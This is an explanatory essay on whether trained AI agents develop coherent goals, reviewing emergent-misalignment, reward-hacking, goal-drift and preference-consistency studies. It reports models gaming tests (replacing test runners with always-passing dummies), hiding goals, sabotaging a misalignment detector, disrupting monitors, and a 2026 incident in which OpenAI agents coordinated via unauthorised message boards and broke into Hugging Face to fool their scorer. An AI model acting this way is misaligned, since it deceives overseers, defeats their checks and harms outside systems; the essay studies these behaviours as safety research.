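Ngo expects advanced AI systems to learn a mixture of values early in training, all of them connected to whatever earned reward. People would approve of some of them, such as honesty and obedience. They would disapprove of others but reward them by mistake. He gives several examples of how a broader value could absorb the mixture:

| Early values | Broader value |
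|---|---|
| Appearing trustworthy, forming emotional connections with people | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Human morality, cooperating with other AI systems | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in ideal conditions |

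The last two might be good news, but the first two worry Ngo because they could turn harmless tendencies into reasons to seize power. He expects an AI with the early mixture of values to behave acceptably, since extreme misconduct would conflict with many of them at once. After systematisation, the AI might treat the values that held it back only as means to other goals. He compares this to a person who cares about honesty, becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying when it helps.

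Ngo makes the same objection to the more hopeful version of shard theory. The overview suggests that if training gives an AI some human values among many strange ones, the human values will bargain for a share of influence as the system gets smarter. He replies that the other motives could form a coalition that leaves the human values with almost no influence.

Training may push towards simplicity, since neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. In grokking, a network that has already learned its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones after a great deal of further training, and the usual explanation is that a simple general solution has taken over. But each training step changes the weights only slightly, so existing values should change slowly. Large networks also have more room than brains to store many separate values, which is one reason Ngo expects early advanced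 systems to be more conservative than people.

Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an AI has learned to want resources of all kinds, and its developers then train it where money is the only resource. Wanting money then earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If the narrower value is simpler for the network to represent, the broader one may disappear. Similarly, people who start out wanting to do good in general sometimes end up caring mainly about one cause. Ngo thinks concretisation could protect against hidden bad goals, because a goal that rarely affects behaviour adds complexity without earning reward.

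The theory therefore allows values to broaden or narrow but gives no way to calculate which will happen in a given case, so almost any result could fit it afterwards. Ngo agrees that it is very speculative and presents it as a step towards clearer concepts.

### Insecure code and bank robbery

The clearest experimental sign that the effects of narrow training can spread came from Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer containing a security weakness. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

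In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and tested how general the effect was. They asked each model 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power didn't count on its own.

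They also replaced the code with advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on wrong answers in any subject became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. For example, when a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

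The models in these experiments learned by imitating bad answers, so they might have just absorbed the tone of those answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini. A grader gave higher scores to inaccurate answers, and the model received only the scores. It still became broadly misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that training brought out something the model could already represent.

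The spread is uneven and depends partly on the model's state before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before that training and found they could use it to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly let the model learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned.

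Robbing a bank and bad car maintenance are alike mainly in that the same sort of person might recommend both. Robbing a bank doesn't promote bad car maintenance, whereas if the habit of writing insecure code had grown into a broad goal, one would expect the new behaviour to have some connection with the old.

### When a model learns to cheat

Developers are unlikely to deliberately train a model on thousands of wrong answers, but cheating on coding tests can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by telling a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents like those Tice and colleagues used. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process that allowed the cheats.

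The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other ways too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in one case, when asked about its goals, the model decided in its private reasoning to hide that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and to say instead that it wanted to help people. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it stayed misaligned in programming tasks.

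Other researchers have had trouble getting such a strong result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the method with four openly available models. The coding tasks allowed three cheats, such as ending the program with a success signal before the tests could run. In the version with synthetic documents, about 70,000 documents described the cheats, and the instructions didn't mention the cheats.

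Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents alone. For each model, the table gives the percentage of misaligned responses after each of two training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The average covers six tests, three of which are in the table.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Betley and colleagues' questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
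|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment in the smaller model comes from a single test, and the rate on that test varied between 39% and 65% depending on the random starting point. That model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the researchers trained it on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. Reading the documents made two of the four models score worse before they had any chance to cheat, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. So some of the spread may come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

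In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, discover cheats on their own across many kinds of coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one set of tasks, they had tried to ensure that no single trick would always work, but the model learned to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success.

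Cheating spread to some tasks unlike those in training, but broad misalignment did not appear. Both models scored close to zero on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. The models were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them in the style of Betley and colleagues, but learning to cheat did not cause that change.

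Wang and colleagues found an intermediate result. A version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on around 80% of coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. But it became more likely to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them, and more likely to remove safety checks that slowed down its work, both of which are closer to cheating than bank robbery is.

### A toolkit or a drive?

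Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. If the models had learned a general drive for reward, they should have improved wherever there was a score to exploit, but their improvement was patchy. In a maze task, the models could have searched the files, found the scoring rule and exploited it. They did so the few times they looked, but they tended to try the first trick they came up with and then stop.

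This looks more like a collection of shards than a systematised value. The tricks appeared mainly in situations like those where they had earned reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar dependence on circumstances. After training on some ways of exploiting a flawed test, Qwen models became better at exploiting unfamiliar flaws only when explicitly asked to cheat. GPT-OSS models improved whether or not anyone asked.

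Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that learning many ways to cheat might prevent a broad change in a model. A model with one reliable trick may come to represent itself as a cheat, whereas one with dozens can treat each as part of a particular job. Synthetic documents may also matter, because they could teach a model that cheating is a single trait that goes with other bad ones. Both ideas are guesses made after the results came in.

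### Giving permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested whether the way they described the cheating mattered. During training, they changed the model's standing instructions to say that exploiting the tests was allowed, a method they call inoculation prompting. The Decoder reports that this greatly reduced the misaligned behaviour, while instructions that strictly forbade cheating increased it. Anthropic says it already uses the method when training Claude, in case it fails to detect some cheating.

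The result makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character it has. A poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't conclude that she is a liar, because bluffing is part of the game. If she had promised to be open about her cards, bluffing would be a betrayal. By this reasoning, a model that cheats after a strict warning is learning to be a character that defies instructions, and such characters do other bad things.

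It makes less sense if the model is learning a goal of scoring well. A successful cheat earns the same reward whether or not the instructions allow it, so that goal should develop in both cases.

The finding needs independent confirmation, though. When Golechha and colleagues tried different instructions, a reader noticed that telling the model to go ahead and cheat had produced the highest average rate of misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The reader and someone who replied agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model partway through training that cheating would be terrible and a sign of a broken AI. Cheating dropped briefly, then came back. The model never mentioned the warning in the reasoning they read, and its broader behaviour hardly changed.

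### A new goal or an old character?

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, in this case 2.1 million. They compared the patterns before and after narrow training and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was active in pretraining text when morally questionable characters were speaking, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to ordinary GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the others were active in sarcastic writing, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

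Their explanation resembles persona selection. Training on wrong answers strengthens whichever characters from pretraining make wrong answers likely, which also strengthens those characters' other behaviour. The written reasoning of some o3-mini models fits this, as it describes adopting a "bad boy" persona. The change is also easy to reverse, as this explanation would suggest. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the 44 questions to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

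The method somewhat favours this explanation, because Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, which made it much better suited to finding characters from that text than to finding anything new. No single villainous character accounts for all the results either. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Still, adding and subtracting the patterns changed behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. A switch towards existing characters is the best current explanation of emergent misalignment.

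This is only partly reassuring, because a character can come with goals. Many fictional machines want to take over the world, and a model that settled into such a character would have a broad goal at once, without building it up from habits. In the same way, a young man who joins a political movement may take on all its aims together, including some he had never thought about. With such a model, it would matter how long it stays in character and whether it pursues the character's aims or only talks about them.

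One way researchers could tell a switch of character from the growth of a new goal is to look at how the new behaviours relate to the old ones. A coding agent whose habits had developed into a desire for good evaluations might delete a bad review, flatter a grader and hide a failure, but it would have no reason to praise a dictator, whereas an agent playing a villain might do all four.

Another test would use the method of Tice and colleagues, who changed the text about AI in a small model's pretraining data. Researchers could remove as many villains and cheats as possible from the pretraining data. If narrow training still had broad effects, a character learned in pretraining would be a less likely cause.

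Timing might also help distinguish a switch of character from systematisation. A switch of character should begin as soon as the bad examples start to make that character more likely. Systematisation, if it resembles grokking, might come long after the model has mastered its tasks and its reward has stopped rising. To see it, researchers would have to keep training a model that already cheats successfully and keep testing whether its separate tricks have started to serve one aim. Yudelson and Ivanov say they can't rule out that a longer or better-tuned run would have made their models seek reward more consistently.

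## Are AI systems' goals coherent today, and is coherence rising?

Narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, but that doesn't show that it has coherent goals. The results of more direct tests depend on how researchers define coherence. Larger models state more consistent preferences than smaller ones, and newer agents keep to an assigned goal better than older ones. On hard problems, though, models often make different mistakes from one attempt to the next. The most striking evidence comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for several days to fool the software they thought was judging them.

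### A parrot or the right to own property

Economists look for contradictions in what people choose, and *Utility Engineering* looks for them in what models say they would choose. The researchers drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then gave 23 models pairs of them and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They asked about each pair several times and swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was a probability. A model might prefer the parrot 80% of the time.

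They then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model answering at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of these sets. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest.

They also checked whether a single set of scores could account for each model's answers. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

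Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much that score varies when the question is repeated, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the parrot has a μ of 1, a bicycle has a μ of 0, and both have a σ of 0.7, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. Such scores predicted the answers of larger models more accurately, including answers the researchers had not used to calculate them.

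Larger models were also more consistent about uncertain outcomes. The score they gave a gamble was closer to the average score of its possible results, weighted by likelihood. This held even when a model had to estimate the odds itself. For example, its score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average of its scores for the individual candidates.

On this evidence, choice consistency rises with scale, at least among the models of early 2025 and earlier. It is less clear that the scores describe what the models want, because the choices were hypothetical. When asked open questions instead, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. The scores therefore help predict answers to other kinds of questions, but they missed many of them.

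The models may also be consistent about someone else's preferences. The researchers found that models' scores become more similar to one another as the models get larger, and they suspect this is because developers pretrain them on much the same text. A large model could have learned from that text how a certain kind of person tends to answer, much as an experienced waiter can consistently rank dishes by what customers like without sharing their tastes.

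### When the answer depends on the question

The researchers average each model's choices over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option appears to choose each outcome half the time and is recorded as indifferent. Averaging helps reveal a preference underneath a bias, but it hides how much any single answer depends on the order. Larger models were more decisive even after the averaging, which suggests that the bias shrinks with scale. The test of money and deadlines by Rios-Sialer and colleagues also suggests this, since a small model's choices depended on which option came first, while leading models nearly always chose correctly.

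The wording of the question also affects the most disturbing result in *Utility Engineering*. The researchers asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. But the researchers say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

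They conclude that thousands of comparisons reveal values that direct questions miss. But the result fits at least as well with a model that has no settled view and answers differently depending on the kind of question. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to see how such a model acts, for example when it divides a limited supply of medicine between two countries.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers almost every time. They chose this example because it was one of the most variable. But they also found that models changed their answer at least once on a large share of difficult science questions, where nobody would expect a preference to matter. They cite a 2026 study by Romanou and others in which rewording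 a question without changing its meaning reduced models' accuracy by up to 12%.

So a model can have a consistent ranking on average and still be unreliable on a single occasion, and an agent usually makes a given choice only once.

### Means, ends and mixed-up goals

There is much less evidence about goal fit. The closest test in *Utility Engineering* concerns means and ends. It uses twenty small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, one starting situation might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%.

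Say the aspiring doctor scores a place at medical school at 10 and any other career at 0. If she has a 70% chance of a place after passing chemistry and a 20% chance after failing it, passing should be worth 7 to her and failing 2. Larger models' scores followed this pattern more closely. The match disappeared when the calculation used unrealistic odds, which suggests that the scores reflect how the model expects one event to lead to another.

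This shows that a model can value a step for the sake of its result. It doesn't show whether a model's aims help or hinder one another, the question Sheldon and Kasser asked people about their strivings. It also doesn't show whether an agent keeps track of which goal is the means and which is the end once it starts work.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave AI agents a simulated investment fund to manage and a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The researchers told the agents to maximise profits for a while as a step towards that goal, then switch back to it. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to return fully to their original goal, although some did much better than others.

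This looks like the student who takes a job to pay the rent and ends up caring about her bank balance for its own sake. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of that change, which researchers call intrinsification. But their further experiments suggest that an agent becomes more inclined to continue the pattern in the record of its work as that record grows. An agent that has bought oil shares for eight quarters may buy them in the ninth because doing so continues the pattern.

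### A fund manager under pressure

The same simulation tested whether agents keep a goal when others want them to drop it, the simplest form of persistence. Each simulated quarter, the agent received an update and then bought or sold shares. Over 30 quarters, it also read emails from dissatisfied investors and news stories about rival funds that did better by pursuing the opposite goal. None of the emails or stories contained an instruction to change its goal.

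Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The maximum score was 1. They ran each version 20 times with four models from 2024.

With instructions that simply stated the goal, agents told to reduce emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profits had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. So agents drifted in both directions, but they gave up profit more readily. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens of text in the hardest setting. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

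Given the reminder's effect, the drift may partly reflect doubt about what the job was. A human manager who got thirty quarters of complaints from the fund's owners might also conclude that they wanted something else. In that case, an agent that changes course is responding reasonably to the people it works for.

Newer agents drift less in this kind of test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept closely to the goal of maximising profits, even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour instead of correcting it. This matters because agents increasingly take over work that other agents have begun.

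The two studies suggest that persistence within a task is improving, though they tested different models in somewhat different conditions. Both studied assigned goals, and a model can follow its instructions for longer without acquiring a goal of its own.

*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, so better persistence is not always good. *Utility Engineering* found a hint of this in models' stated preferences. When asked to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed, larger models tended to dislike the reversal of their strongest preferences more than smaller models did. The paper stresses that this does not show today's models actively resisting change.

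### Splitting a mistake in two

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, examines what a model's failures have in common. They reason that a model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, whereas the failures of a model with no steady aim should vary.

They borrowed a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct behaviour. Variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it has variance. Statisticians usually apply the formula by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same task many times.

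Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 when almost none of the error is systematic. It doesn't measure how often a model fails, so an excellent model and a poor one can have the same value.

### Three agents and one test

A single pass-or-fail test shows how the measure works and how it can mislead. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct result is always 1. In this example, an agent passes a proportion p of its attempts.

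- Each failure is a distance of 1 from the correct result and each pass a distance of 0, so the average squared error is 1 − p.
- The agent's average result is p, so its squared bias is (1 − p)².
- The variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error gives p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is p. On a single test, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate. (An agent that always passes has no error to divide.)

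| Agent | Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nearly always passes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The best agent has the highest error-incoherence. Its average behaviour is nearly right, so almost all of its error counts as departure from its own average. But the measure doesn't show why it departs. The value is 0.9 whether the agent makes a careless slip one time in ten or, one time in ten, notices that nobody seems to be watching and deliberately breaks the program for some purpose of its own.

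A low value isn't evidence of a goal either. The agent that always fails may lack software that the test requires, in which case it would fail the same way every time without having a goal.

Error-incoherence also depends on how failures are spread over different tests. An agent that always passes nine of ten tests and always fails the tenth would have an overall pass rate of 90%, like the best agent in the table, but an error-incoherence of 0, because its results on each test never vary.

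### Thirty attempts at every question

Hägele and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family of openly available models, which come in several sizes. The models answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being shut down. They also tried to repair 500 software faults. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times, because the overall estimates became stable at about that number. On multiple-choice questions, the leading models could give a probability for every option. The researchers measured the error on these questions with a formula suited to probabilities, and splitting the error another way gave similar results.

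The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer. This held for every leading model and every kind of task, including software faults, where length was measured in actions instead of words.

Hägele and colleagues tested whether question difficulty could explain the whole pattern, since long reasoning usually means a hard question. They split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. The way error-incoherence is calculated on a single test doesn't explain the result either. Models pass less often on questions that need long reasoning, and a lower pass rate on a single test means lower error-incoherence.

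Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself probably doesn't cause the incoherence. When a model reasons for unusually long without being told to, its reasoning may already have gone wrong.

The results for model size are less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. As the models got larger, their remaining mistakes on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but Llama 3 did not.

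In another experiment, which avoided the complications of language, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The larger networks had learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. If advanced AI develops in the same way, it may have the right goal but pursue it badly. However, the right goal was already known in this experiment.

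They also report a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023, in which people ranked 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Those that five people ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by six others. Because the survey measured people's impressions of intelligence, it is weak evidence about intelligence itself.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can seldom use this method, because many actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and repeated.

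### What the right answers leave out

These measurements are careful, but they only weakly support Hägele and colleagues' forecast that accidents are more likely than steady pursuit of misaligned goals.

The study can measure bias only on tasks that have a correct answer. It measures how far a model is from that answer, which may have little to do with the model's own goals. A coding agent that copied a published fix every time would pass every test, so the study would count no error, even though the agent would be pursuing a proxy with perfect consistency.

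Hägele and colleagues partly concede this. They divide bias into two parts: how far a model falls short of its training objective, and how far that objective falls short of what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. By their own analysis, then, models would steadily pursue proxies in the cases that worry people most. They recommend more research on reward hacking.

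The safety questions come closer to measuring a model's own preferences, so variable answers to them count against the model having settled preferences. But they are still questionnaire answers, as are the responses used to infer preferences in *Utility Engineering*. The ship-dispatching model endorsed its charter in conversation while choosing profit, so a model can also be consistent in what it says or in what it does without being consistent in both.

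The study also compares separate attempts, which can hide coherence within an attempt. For example, an agent might adopt a different bad plan on each attempt and pursue it skilfully for a week. Its behaviour would vary widely between attempts but would not look erratic within any one of them.

Finally, the models date from 2025. Agents can now work on much longer tasks, and one group has shown that they can be very persistent.

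### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a round of tests with ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Within days, some had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Early reports treated the break-in as theft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different view of the motive.

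Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had included some weaknesses that can't be exploited. These agents looked for another way to pass and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. METR thinks OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

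The agents' written reasoning supports this. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to computers and accounts they could share. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Written reasoning can leave out real causes, but here the agents' actions point the same way, since they already had the answers they might otherwise have been trying to steal.

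The agents were persistent. About 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agent that started the board passed its work on to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed much of the effort. Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, says in her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that some projects outlasted the agents that began them. She contrasts this with six months earlier, when the typical known case was a single agent altering some tests so that it would pass.

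One incident can't establish a trend, and the model behind most of it was unusual. OpenAI describes it as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, and calls it the "highly-persistent internal model", a name METR's report also uses. Greenblatt estimates that roughly 5% of the activity came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident also shows that error-incoherence can fail to distinguish coordinated failures from unrelated accidents. Suppose there had been exactly 20,000 agents, and the only test was whether each agent stayed out of the attack. With 700 failures, the pass rate would be 96.5% and error-incoherence would be 0.965, close to the maximum. This is a crude calculation, because the agents had different tasks and not all of them came across the message board. But the figure would be the same whether the 700 coordinated for days, as they did, or each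 got into Hugging Face by accident for a different reason. Cooperation may even have made the group steadier than its individual members, because agents checked and corrected one another's work, much as averaging several answers gives a steadier result than any one of them.

### A lasting goal or a task pursued hard?

Some people think the incident shows only an AI system pursuing its assigned task. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treats it as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives they are given. One reader of Cotra's article wondered whether "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system that was simply trying very hard to complete its task.

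The behaviour of the agent that directed much of the work fits this reading. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ones running its test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access to other people's systems for its own sake would have had no reason to stop there. The evidence is thin, though, because the agent's record ends soon afterwards, and METR says it may just have run out of budget.

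But OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular weaknesses, not to pass the test by any means available, and METR found agents joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Passing the test was a proxy for the skill it measures, and the agents kept pursuing that proxy when the task itself was impossible. In the terms of this comparison, that is a misaligned goal, and it persisted for days.

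Some agents also did things that a wish to pass their own test can't explain. Cotra describes agents that risked failing so that the group could learn something about the scorer, and agents that helped others with no benefit to themselves. Some of them believed they were bound to fail because they had already seen an answer, so they may have had little to lose. Others may have been copying how team members behave in their training text. Either way, the group's aim was broader than each agent's, and shard theory and value systematisation both predict that goals will broaden. But the broader aim came from cooperation, and there is no sign that anything changed inside any individual agent.

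Within the test, the goal lasted for several days and outlived the agents that started it, because they wrote down what they were doing. The one hint that it lasted longer is a talk, mentioned by Greenblatt, in which OpenAI said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Training may have strengthened a habit of cooperating to cheat, which each new agent would then start with, or separate groups of agents may have found the same solution to the same problem. The investigation covered only about a week in July, so it can't show which explanation is right.

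In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, readers complained that the investigators were not free to ask why the behaviour arose. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. The Decoder reported that, before its own report came out, METR had called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produces them.

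An experiment could separate the two readings without any real break-in. Researchers could give agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment, wait until they start studying the scorer, and then announce that nobody will score the work. An agent that was only pursuing its task hard should then stop studying the scorer, since doing so would no longer help it. Researchers could also give the same model a new job with a different scorer, or with none, and leave notes about the old scorer where it could find them. If it went back to those notes, the goal would have outlasted the original task.

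## What gives human goals unity that trained agents lack?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued one aim for several days. The student who wants to be a doctor may pursue hers for decades, but she has a body whose needs she must balance, a limited lifespan, people who remember what she said she would do, and a brain that keeps learning. A trained agent has no clear counterpart to any of these.

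An AI without these conditions might still have steady goals, because the conditions also disrupt people's goals, as when tiredness keeps the student from revising. Such an AI has less reason to organise its goals, but also less to interrupt any goal it has. Language models also develop in a different order from children, because they learn from adults' writing before any reward training and may pick up a ready-made character from it.

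### Needs that come back

A body forces a person to compare things as different as sleep and food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe mathematically how animals might do this. Each need, such as glucose or warmth, has a setpoint, and the formula combines all the shortfalls into one number:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

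Here h₁* is the setpoint for the first need, h₁ is its current level, and n and m control how strongly large shortfalls count. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, although it covers every need. The reward from a meal or a nap is how much it reduces D.

Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and the student's hunger is 2 units from its setpoint. A snack would reduce it to 1. The snack's value depends on how tired she is:

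| Sleep shortfall | Value of the snack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 |

When her sleep shortfall is 3, a nap that reduces it to 2 is worth 4.2, so she naps before she eats. After the nap, the snack is worth 1.5. Similarly, in animals, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Impatience also has a use in this model. If the student didn't discount future rewards, her rewards over a week would add up to D at the start minus D at the end, so starving for six days and then eating would be worth as much as eating every day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that once an animal discounts the future, getting the most reward and staying closest to its setpoints require the same behaviour. Their result holds for exponential as well as hyperbolic discounting, so it doesn't explain why the student changes her mind between Sunday and Thursday.

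Bodily needs also have a natural stopping point. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths. Animals that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never learned to peck it. When researchers delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the mixture. They apparently sought water for its taste but stopped according to how much they had taken in.

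Taste is a proxy for nutrition, and it can mislead. Animals will work for saccharine, which has no calories. But animals also have internal shortages that shrink as they get nutrients. A coding agent that has learned to seek passing tests may have nothing similar, so its hundredth success could attract it as much as its first.

The evidence for this model comes from proofs, simulations and animal experiments. Later work, such as *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applies it to the appetite for salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes the approach as explaining short-term behaviour from the bottom up. The model can show how a person chooses between a nap and a snack, but none of this work shows that such choices ever lead to a lasting goal such as a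 career.

An AI without a body has one less reason to unify its tendencies. But if it did acquire a lasting goal, hunger and fatigue would not interrupt it. Developers could build in similar needs, each with a target level to maintain, as researchers already do with simulated agents.

### Running out of time

A person has only one life. If the student spends her twenties training as a doctor, she can't also spend them training as a lawyer, so she has to choose. A developer, however, can start one copy of an agent on each job.

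People's goals also depend on how much time they expect to have left. According to *The Influence of a Sense of Time on Human Development* (Carstensen, 2006), remaining time gradually becomes a better predictor of people's motives than their age. People who expect a long future invest in knowledge and new contacts, while those who expect a short one put more weight on what is emotionally meaningful now.

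In a typical experiment, people choose whether to spend half an hour with someone close to them, someone they could learn from, or someone who might matter to them later. Older people tend to choose the person close to them, while younger people spread their choices more evenly. When younger people imagine that they are about to move across the country, they choose like older people.

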